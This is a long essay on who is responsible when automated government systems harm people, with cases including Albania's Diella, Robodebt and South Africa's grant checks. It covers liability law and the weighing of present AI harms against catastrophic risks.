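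A year after Diella's appointment, its work on tenders had hardly begun. The head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency told journalists that the project was still in development and that staff had only just drafted the technical specifications. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* covers a video of 17 November 2026, in the avatar's voice, that promoted a plan for centralised purchasing. According to the video, Diella handled about 20,000 interactions a day with citizens, mostly helping them to find and complete forms, and procurement was still future work. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, for the new purchasing system. None of these accounts describes Diella scoring a bid or awarding a contract, so despite its ministerial title it has much less control over people's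 lives than the Arkansas formula had.

Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The agency's director and deputy director face charges of violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported in August 2026 that nobody had yet been indicted.

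No evidence links Diella to rigged tenders. Its development was not among the suspect contracts, and Vanguardia reports no sign that anyone used the platform for wrongdoing. But a program that compares bids can't detect a threat made to a bidder. Prosecutors suspect the group of kidnapping a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatening to kill him unless he withdrew his complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*.

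The government never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The president's decrees appointing the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, but that doesn't establish which official must give reasons to a company that loses a tender. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), two Albanian civil society groups, found that the country's AI rules offered technical guidance without clear legal duties, and had no mechanism for oversight or for assigning responsibility. The government has since opened a consultation on a draft law aligned with the EU's AI Act (Këshilli i Ministrave's *Projektligj për inteligjencën artificiale*).

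Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. On 8 October 2026 the Court rejected the request by a majority, without ruling on the merits. In its reasons, published a month later, the Court said that the decrees addressed one person, the prime minister, and so set no general rule for it to review. It also said that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the powers of state institutions (24 Orë, *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*, 2026).

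The Court nevertheless called Diella, the virtual minister, a program with no rights of its own, to which the rules on who may hold office do not apply, in a passage quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Using AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that responsibility therefore stays with whichever body or official holds the power by law, and that technology is no excuse for avoiding it. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister has to be a human being who can answer politically and legally for decisions, and that presenting software as one was more than a matter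 of image.

The majority's principle rules out blaming Diella, but it assigns responsibility to an office rather than a person. If the software one day ranks bids and a purchasing officer signs the result, the officer's ministry will be legally responsible. The principle doesn't settle whether the officer deserves any blame.

### Four questions in one

People who ask who is responsible for a harm may want to know who caused it, who is to blame, who must explain it, or who must pay for it. These are often different people.

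A person causes a harm, roughly, if it would not have happened without what she did, so many people can help cause the same harm. An Arkansas nurse who truthfully recorded Louella Jones's answers helped cause the cut in Jones's care, because the formula required those answers. But the nurse was not to blame, because a person is to blame only if she did something wrong when she could have known better and acted differently.

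The duty to explain a decision belongs to whoever has the relevant knowledge or power, even if they did nothing wrong. The EU's highest court held that SCHUFA had this duty, even though a lender had refused the loan, because only SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the credit score. The duty to pay can depend even less on fault. An employer normally has to pay for damage that a careless employee causes at work, however well it chose and trained that employee. Australia paid its second Robodebt settlement with public money, partly from the victims' own taxes, rather than with money from the two officials whom the anti-corruption agency found to have acted corruptly.

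Compensation, explanation, correction and blame should be considered separately, because settling one does not settle the others. An agency that refunds a wrongly collected debt may not have explained the mistake, and can go on making it with everyone else. A minister who resigns has accepted blame but has not compensated anyone by resigning.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

A responsibility gap is a harm for which, it is argued, nobody meets the usual conditions for blame because a machine's behaviour was neither foreseen nor controlled. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument, in the form that philosophers usually discuss, runs as follows:

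1. A person is to blame for what a machine does only if she could foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns acts on patterns it found in data or in its own experience, so its makers and operators cannot fully foresee or control what it will do.
3. The machine cannot be to blame either.
4. Therefore some harms done by learning machines are nobody's fault.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered, which would be a war crime if a human pilot did it. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets. Even if they gave no warning, Sparrow thinks they are not responsible for an autonomous machine's choices, just as parents are not responsible for a grown child's. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did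 not select the target. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense, because it cannot suffer. Matthias thought society would have to deal with this gap in responsibility, since it was unlikely to give up learning machines. Sparrow instead concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

The argument does not apply to fixed rules such as Robodebt's averaging or the Arkansas tiers, because the people who chose them could foresee their effects. It also fails where an official could have caught the system's mistake before acting on it. Justin Fox could not predict what ChatGPT would write about a humanities grant, but he had the answers in a spreadsheet before he sent the cancellation letters. The British liver models are a better candidate for a responsibility gap, since nobody wrote a rule that cancer prolongs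 life. But their designers could have compared predictions for similar patients with and without cancer before using the score. A real gap requires behaviour that reasonable testing would have missed and that caused harm before anyone could intervene.

### Replies to the argument

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum identifies four obstacles to holding people responsible for harm caused by computer systems: the number of people who work on a system, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the ease of blaming the computer, and software companies' practice of claiming ownership while disclaiming liability. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. A programming error contributed, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware that would have blocked an overdose, tested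 the machine poorly, and been slow to believe reports of injuries.

With so many contributors, an investigator may struggle to find out who did what, but some of them may still have done wrong. One person's blame also doesn't shrink because others share it. If two guards both leave their posts and a thief walks in, each is as much to blame as if he had been the only guard.

Nissenbaum's reply shows that someone can be to blame even when we don't know who, but it doesn't address the claim that a learning machine can act in ways nobody expected. Critics answer that claim by pointing to the decision to use the machine. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it hits someone, but he is to blame because he chose to drink and drive. An agency makes the same kind of choice when it puts an unpredictable system in charge of people's incomes without testing it or giving staff a way to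 stop it.

This reply is stronger when a system makes many decisions. In the fraud test described earlier, the agency could foresee that it would accuse about 49,500 honest people in every million claims, even though it could not foresee which ones. If it cut off their benefits automatically, it could not excuse itself by saying that each case was a surprise. The reply fits population harm better than it fits Sparrow's example, because an army that sends out one experimental aircraft may have no such figures.

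Defenders of the gap can answer that some decisions to use a system are reasonable. Suppose an agency tests a model thoroughly, finds that it makes fewer mistakes than staff do, monitors it and offers quick appeals, and the model still harms someone in a way that no test would have revealed. The agency took a justified risk, so it seems right to conclude that nobody is to blame, as when a well-tested vaccine injures one patient in a million. This conclusion is less alarming than it sounds, because the agency can still explain what happened and compensate the person harmed. Some people will still want to punish someone for a serious wrong, and John Danaher warns in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that this wish may lead them to blame the wrong person.

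In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human is often wrongly blamed when an automated system fails. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Many accounts emphasised the pilots' errors. Elish gives more weight to the automation, which had deprived them of that practice and then handed them control in an emergency.

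A person supervising an automated system can be partly to blame for the harm it causes. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators criticised her, Uber's poor safety procedures and its weak supervision of drivers. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber.

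Public agencies are now creating many jobs in which officials cannot correct a system's decisions. In Australia, for example, the law forbids assessment delegates from changing the algorithm's result, so blaming a delegate for a wrong level of home care would mean blaming her for obeying the law. An official deserves blame for a system's mistake only to the extent that she had the authority to correct it, enough information to notice it and time to check for it.

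### Whether a system could be responsible itself

The gap argument also assumes that the machine cannot be to blame. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit give three conditions for holding an agent responsible: it faces a choice between options that can be right or wrong, it has the understanding and evidence to judge them, and it has the control to choose between them. They apply these conditions to organisations. A company has no feelings apart from those of its members, but it can gather evidence, debate and adopt a policy, and change course after criticism. Both the law and ordinary people hold companies responsible.

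List extended the comparison to software in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). If an organisation can be responsible without being conscious, a lack of consciousness can't be the reason for excluding machines. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or some person or organisation has accepted liability.

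A fixed formula clearly fails the test because it makes no judgments. Whether language models pass is less clear. They can set out the moral reasons for and against a decision and revise an answer when someone objects, but philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to understanding. The models' answers can also depend heavily on how an operator words the instructions, which casts doubt on their control over their choices. Even a system that met all three conditions would be harder to penalize than a company. A fine takes money from a company and gives its managers a reason to avoid another, but a program normally owns nothing, and deleting it would not compensate the people it harmed.

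Critics object that blaming a machine would mainly protect its makers. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that people could use such artificial persons to escape liability, as they already do with shell companies. If a benefits system were a legal person with €10,000 in its account and did €5 million of damage, its victims would recover 0.2% of their losses. Compulsory insurance would help, but a law could just as easily require the agency that uses the system to buy it.

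Air Canada's website chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The American judge in the humanities grants case likewise refused to let the government treat ChatGPT as a separate party.

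List's view still allows people to be held responsible. A company and its directors can both be guilty, so a machine and its makers could in principle both be responsible. In practice, though, people who face a lawsuit have a strong incentive to blame the machine, and being able to sue the software would not have given any of the victims in the earlier cases a remedy.

### Dividing responsibility in one case

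Suppose a legislature orders an agency to allocate home care by software and forbids staff to change the results. The agency buys a tool from a vendor, which built it on a language model made by another company, the developer. Officials visit applicants and write reports, which the tool uses to assign weekly hours of care. To save money, the vendor's program passes only the first few pages of each report to the model. The reports describe help needed at night at the end, so 2,000 of the 40,000 applicants get five hours a week less than they should. The vendor had assured the agency that the tool read whole reports, and the agency never checked. After eight weeks, complaints reveal the fault, but the agency keeps using the tool for the rest of the year.

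| Party | Part in causing the harm | Blame | Must explain | Must pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Banned corrections | For removing a safeguard, if it had been warned | The ban, to voters | Nothing directly |
| Agency | Bought the tool untested and ignored complaints | Heavy, above all after week 8 | Each result, to the person affected | The victims, in full |
| Vendor | Cut the reports short | For the fault and the false assurance | How the tool works, to the agency and auditors | The agency, for a share |
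| Model developer | Supplied the model | None | The model's known limits | Nothing |
| Front-line official | Wrote the report | None, if she passed on what she noticed | What she saw and whom she told | Nothing |

The victims lose 10,000 hours a week, or 520,000 over the year. The agency could have prevented the losses of the last 44 weeks, 440,000 hours or 85% of the total, by acting on the complaints. The vendor's fault caused all 520,000. The two figures add up to more than the total loss because both parties are to blame for those 440,000 hours. The victims can be compensated only once for each hour, so someone has to decide how much of the compensation each party pays.

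The agency should pay the victims first and then recover the vendor's share. A woman who has lost five hours of help a week cannot be expected to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the program around it or the contract. The agency can demand the records, and it made the harmful decision on her behalf.

The table would change if the facts were different. The developer would share the blame if it knowingly hid that its model overlooked the ends of long documents. The official would also share the blame if she had the power to correct results and half an hour for each case but approved results unread. If her manager gave her one minute for each case, most of her blame would move to the manager. If the tool worked perfectly but the legislature had funded too few hours, suing the vendor would achieve nothing because the harm would come from the budget.

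### What the law offered by December 2026

No existing law clearly divides responsibility for harm caused by AI systems. The European Union came closest to a special rule in 2022, when the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's proven fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who sue over a company's carelessness must therefore rely on each country's ordinary rules, and usually have to prove who was careless and how that led to the harm. This is hardest when several companies built the system and all keep its workings secret.

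The revised Product Liability Directive helps some victims. It counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

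The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. A patient injured by defective software could claim, but a Dutch parent ordered to repay €14,400 because of a defective risk score could not, unless the debt also made her medically ill. An agency that writes and runs its own formula may fall outside the directive, because the rules concern commercial products. People who lose money can sometimes claim under the General Data Protection Regulation, which allows compensation for financial loss and distress when an organisation breaks data protection law. The regulation offers little to someone harmed by a harsh rule if the agency handled their data lawfully.

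The AI Act is meant to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. It classifies AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk, which requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, leaving claimants without this protection until then. The Act is also not intended to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a European system that copied Robodebt's income averaging would probably fall outside it even after 2027.

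A South African court ruled against an automated benefit system, but the government appealed. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 and paid R370 a month (about US$23) to people with almost nothing. Regulations adopted in 2022 allowed only online applications and, in many cases, treated automated checks of bank accounts and government databases as final. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, when the government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

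One test for income was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit. If a woman's brother sent her R700 to buy medicine for their mother, the money would look like income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in the same article, republished by allAfrica, that the databases were also outdated and full of errors, so they probably showed some unemployed people as employed. Appeals were online too, which shut out people who had failed to apply properly because they had no internet access.

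Software can't account for the whole fall of more than 10 million, because the 2022 regulations also tightened the income limit. People chose to treat every deposit as income, just as people chose to use averaging in Australia. Automation let the agency apply that choice to millions of bank accounts at little cost, and the bad data caused more mistakes.

In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order under challenge, so the ruling does not help applicants refused in the meantime. Even if the ruling survives all appeals, people refused in earlier years would not automatically be repaid. Someone wrongly refused for a year lost R4,440, which is a lot for a person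 with no income but too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

Australia still had no general law on automated decisions more than three years after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported. In September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when a system had made a decision about them, explain the grounds for it and guarantee a right to a review. The bill was still before the House of Representatives in early November, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). The government is preparing its own framework and finished public consultation on it in January 2025, but has given no date for a draft.

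iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Senate passed the bill to let aged-care assessors overrule the algorithm, but the lower house had not. It also describes a government bill on disability support that would, by contrast, let computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that people would find it harder to have such decisions reviewed.

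Under Chaney's bill, Robodebt's victims would have learned about the income averaging. The bill would help less when a formula set in the rules is applied correctly but gives an older person the wrong level of care, because a reviewer bound by the same rules must reach the same result. Even a successful review can restore her hours of care only from that day on, and cannot make up for the help she missed while she waited.

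## How these harms compare with other risks

A government that knows who is responsible for a harm must still decide how much to spend on preventing it. Governments and charities can't pay for everything, and people who could audit a benefits system could instead work on keeping AI out of weapons. To choose, governments and charities need a way to compare a harm that has already happened to several hundred thousand people with one that might someday happen to everyone.

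### What to compare

Seven features of a risk affect how much it matters. The table compares Robodebt with the scenario in which people permanently lose influence to AI.

| Feature | Robodebt | Permanent loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | More than 440,000 | Up to everyone alive, and later generations |
| Severity for each person | Debt and distress for many, death for a few | Anything from having no say to lacking food |
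| Duration | Four years, and longer for redress | Permanent by definition |
| Probability | It happened | No agreed estimate |
| Reversibility | The government could return money but not lives | None by definition |
| Who bears the loss | People who had claimed benefits | Most people, perhaps excluding a few owners and rulers |
| What people can do about it | Publish the rule and confirm income with employers | Uncertain, because nobody has tested a remedy at that scale |

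The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by scope and severity, on a grid that Grey and Segerie reproduce. A harm is "endurable" if it is significant but doesn't ruin a person's life, and "crushing" if it kills her or permanently and drastically worsens her life. Robodebt was endurable for most of its victims and crushing for some, so it doesn't fit in a single position on the grid.

Reversibility matters partly because people can learn from disasters they recover from. Australia held an inquiry into Robodebt, and other governments can read its findings. People would have no chance to apply the lessons of a permanent loss of control, so some researchers favour working on unlikely but irreversible disasters as well as current harms.

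### An illustrative calculation

Multiplying the number of people, the severity, the duration and the probability gives an expected loss. The figures here are illustrations, not estimates. The unit is a healthy-year equivalent, which is worth one year of one person's life at full wellbeing. Suppose a scheme about the size of Robodebt costs 400,000 people a tenth of their wellbeing for two years:

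400,000 × 0.1 × 2 = 80,000 healthy-year equivalents

Suppose a worldwide scenario would cost 8 billion people a tenth of their wellbeing for 50 years:

8,000,000,000 × 0.1 × 50 = 40,000,000,000 healthy-year equivalents

If the scheme is certain and the scenario has probability *p*, the expected losses are equal when

*p* = 80,000 / 40,000,000,000 = 0.000002

or 2 in a million. If *p* is one in a thousand, the scenario's expected loss is 500 times the scheme's. If *p* is one in 100 million, it is only a two-hundredth of the scheme's.

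A funder also needs to know how much of each loss its money would prevent. Suppose an audit team would stop the scheme after six months instead of two years, saving 60,000 healthy-year equivalents. Research on the scenario would do as much good for the same price if it cut the scenario's probability by 1.5 in a million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the funder would be comparing a fairly predictable benefit with a guess.

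### Why the sum does not settle priorities

Any estimate of the probability is a judgement, because there is no record of past civilisations that handed their institutions to AI. Informed people disagree widely even about better-defined outcomes, such as human extinction. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a forecasting tournament held in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 0.38%. The two groups debated for months but hardly changed their estimates.

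Both figures are far above 2 in a million, but they are for extinction, which is a different outcome from the one in the calculation. Nobody has published a well-supported probability for gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki analyse how AI might lead to permanent disasters but deliberately give no probability.

A large enough hypothetical loss can also make any present harm look trivial in a calculation of this kind, however weak the evidence for that loss. If the scenario lasted 5,000 years instead of 50, a probability of 2 in 100 million would be enough to match the scheme's expected harm. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold, such as one in 100,000, would limit this problem but could exclude serious risks. For example, it would exclude a thousand separate dangers with a probability of one in a million each, which add up to about one in a thousand.

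Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that the difficulty is hard to escape. They consider a series of trades, each of which slightly lowers the chance of a good outcome and makes that outcome enormously better. Each trade looks worth taking, but someone who takes them all ends up with almost no chance of getting anything. Avoiding this means either refusing a trade that looks excellent or giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The puzzle matters only if the probability is tiny. A risk of one in a thousand is an ordinary reason for precaution, and people insure their houses against fires that are not much more likely.

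The sum leaves out rights and how the harm is distributed. The total would still be 80,000 if the scheme had instead killed 2,000 people who each had 40 healthy years left. The sum also gives no weight to wrongs that cause people no loss, which was sometimes true of the Dutch model's discrimination. Nor does it account for who is doing the harm. A government that is taking money unlawfully has to stop, even if spending that money on preventing a future disaster would produce a larger expected benefit.

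### What human officials would have done

A list of harms caused by software leaves out what officials would have done in the software's place. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared American judges who heard similar asylum claims. Colombians in Miami had an 88% chance of winning before one immigration judge and a 5% chance before another in the same building. With rates that far apart, at least one of the two judges must have decided many cases wrongly.

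Benefit decisions also vary depending on who makes them. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) used differences in strictness among American disability examiners to estimate that the initial decision depended on the examiner for 23% of applicants.

Officials also discriminate. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2019), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 American offices, such as libraries and school districts. Senders with distinctively Black names were almost four percentage points less likely to get a reply. A missing reply is a small harm, but the experiment is strong evidence of unequal treatment because the emails differed only in the sender's name.

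Human administrators can also harm populations. In Britain's Windrush scandal, officials, employers and landlords demanded documents that many long-settled residents from the Caribbean had never needed. Some lost jobs, homes or medical treatment, and the Home Office wrongly detained or deported others. As with Robodebt, a strict policy required people to prove their innocence with records they didn't have, but the Windrush policy was enforced mostly by people rather than by an automated system.

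Formulas have often predicted better than experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in at most about one study in six.

Two later studies estimated the benefits of using algorithms in public decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used New York bail records to simulate an algorithm that decided whom to release before trial. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. *Improving Refugee Integration Through Data-Driven Algorithmic Assignment* (Bansak and colleagues, 2018) estimated that using an algorithm to help choose where refugees settle could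 raise their employment by roughly 40% to 70% in the United States and Switzerland.

Both estimates come from past records, not from systems in use. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues inferred this from similar defendants whom lenient judges had released. In practice, sending many refugees to the town with the best record could fill the available jobs there. The randomised trial in Wisconsin described earlier used a different algorithm on live cases and found that replacing the judge with it would have made decisions worse.

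These successes also involve outcomes that someone eventually records, such as an arrest or a job. No record shows how many hours of help Louella Jones should have received, so these studies are weak evidence about formulas that allocate home care.

The people who would otherwise make these decisions can also get worse at them once they stop practising. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. If an agency replaces its staff with software, the software may outperform the remaining staff ten years later partly because they have had so little practice.

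### Where risk assessments place these harms

More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), leaving out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered.

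Most of the documented scandals fall outside the report by Bengio and colleagues because Robodebt and the Arkansas formula used fixed rules and the Dutch model did only one job. The closest chapter, on human autonomy, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement the work of other bodies that consider the older harms, such as a United Nations scientific panel, so leaving those harms out was not a judgement that they are small.

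The MIT AI Risk Repository collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and sorts them into seven domains, such as misinformation and discrimination, and 24 narrower categories. The number of entries in a category reflects how often people have written about a risk and doesn't measure how much damage it does. Sorting by category can also split up a single scandal. In the Dutch case, the model belongs under discrimination and the blacklist under privacy, while the all-or-nothing repayment rule was not an AI risk.

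Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate the 24 categories. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and participants could revise their answers after seeing everyone else's anonymous ratings and reasons. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The five categories with the highest average severity, if nobody takes new precautions, were:

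| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Discrimination is not among them. Concentration of power is the closest to gradual disempowerment, and it still had an 11% probability of catastrophe when the specialists assumed cost-effective precautions. Overreliance on AI, which covers some of what went wrong when officials trusted a system's output, ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked all the participants to name their three greatest concerns.

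The severity scale partly explains this. It defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than US$100 billion in losses. Robodebt's refunds and cancelled debts came to A$1.76 billion, a little over US$1 billion, which would count as "severe". It would take dozens of Robodebts at once to reach the financial threshold for a catastrophe. Robodebt's three known suicides would count only as "substantial", the level for 1 to 99 casualties.

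The average severity score also hides how much worse a catastrophe is than lesser harms, a difference that dominates the healthy-year calculation. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the score multiplies each severity level, from 1 to 5, by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose one risk is certain to be "substantial", and another has a 50% chance of being negligible and a 50% chance of being catastrophic. Both score 3, although the first causes at most 99 casualties and the second could have an expected toll of over 500,000 deaths. This happens because the score counts a catastrophe as only one level above the next-worst outcome. Comparisons should therefore include the probability of catastrophe as well as the average.

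Those probabilities are hard to combine. The specialists gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If the categories were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If one disaster could count under several categories, that chance could be as low as about 22%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the specialists for a combined probability and warn readers not to infer a high one.

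The researchers who ran the survey also acknowledge that its volunteers may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance by 2030 of a much worse disaster, one that causes about 800 million deaths. The survey did not cover which precautions would work or what they would cost, so its ranking of dangers does not show how best to spend money on reducing them.

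The specialists rated AI users and the people affected by AI decisions, who include benefit claimants and patients, as the most vulnerable groups, but considered general-purpose AI developers and governments the most responsible for reducing the risks. An agency has less reason to prevent a mistake if the harm falls on other people.

### What incident counts miss

Incident databases record harms that have already happened, so they don't depend on guesses about the future. Grey and Segerie report that by 2025 the AI Incident Database held over 1,000 cases in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm. MIT Sloan describes a separate tracker that links more than 1,400 incidents to the risks in the MIT repository.

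The number of incidents is a poor measure of harm because one incident can affect one person or hundreds of thousands. If a database lists Air Canada's misleading chatbot and Robodebt as one incident each, ten more chatbot errors would add ten times as much to the count as another Robodebt. Recording the number of people affected and the size of their losses would help, but for many systems nobody has worked out either figure.

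Some harms never enter a database because the victims don't know that software was involved. The American humanities scholars received letters that didn't mention ChatGPT, and Sarah Meredith discovered Britain's liver score by accident. Other victims know about the software but can't tell that its result was wrong. An older Australian who is placed one funding level too low may conclude that the government is stingy. Databases probably also lack cases from countries or in languages that their editors follow less closely.

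A strict definition of AI excludes still more cases, including Robodebt and the Arkansas formula. If the definition is loose enough to count every faulty spreadsheet in government, the total is a poor measure of harm from AI.

Counts of reported harms also don't show how many decisions the systems made. If reports double in a year while the number of automated decisions triples, the rate of reported harm per decision has fallen by a third. If journalists have become more interested in AI, the true rate may have fallen further. Counts also leave out the mistakes that a system prevented, so they can't show whether it did better than the staff it replaced. Bengio and colleagues note that poor incident reporting makes it hard to tell how well AI developers' safety measures work.

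### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was causing harm today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Members of Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, but accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

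The argument behind these complaints is that attention is scarce, so a legislature that spends its few AI hearings on extinction has less time for benefit systems. Companies may prefer a debate about imaginary future products to one about damage they could be sued for now. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* says that rich countries focused on existential risk can overlook actual suffering in poorer ones.

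*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of catastrophe increases investment in AI, which then draws attention away from present harms. It suggests that the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did attract money, critics would still have to show that the extra investment had this effect on attention. The paper grants that executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could be a distraction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and contends that concern about one danger generally doesn't reduce concern about another.

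Some remedies address both current harms and future risks. Independent audits, records of how a system reached its results, and staff who can run a service without the system would protect benefit claimants today and make it easier to take control back from a more powerful system later. Other work, such as testing whether a model can help design a virus, competes for the same money but does not help people whose benefits have stopped.

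Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about current problems. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Each participant saw five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic (AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits), except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ between groups.

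The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | n/a | +0.12 |
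| Likelihood in the next ten years (1 to 10) | n/a | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | n/a | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If reading about catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of effects they tested. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger. The only effect that clearly survived the correction was the increase of 0.18. In the third experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

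This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make ordinary people dismiss present harms, but the experiments didn't test whether years of such coverage would. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, since they could give every risk a 9, whereas a minister with one team of inspectors has to choose where to send it. The critics worry mostly about institutions, and the experiments didn't measure what legislators debate, which research gets money or which experts governments consult.

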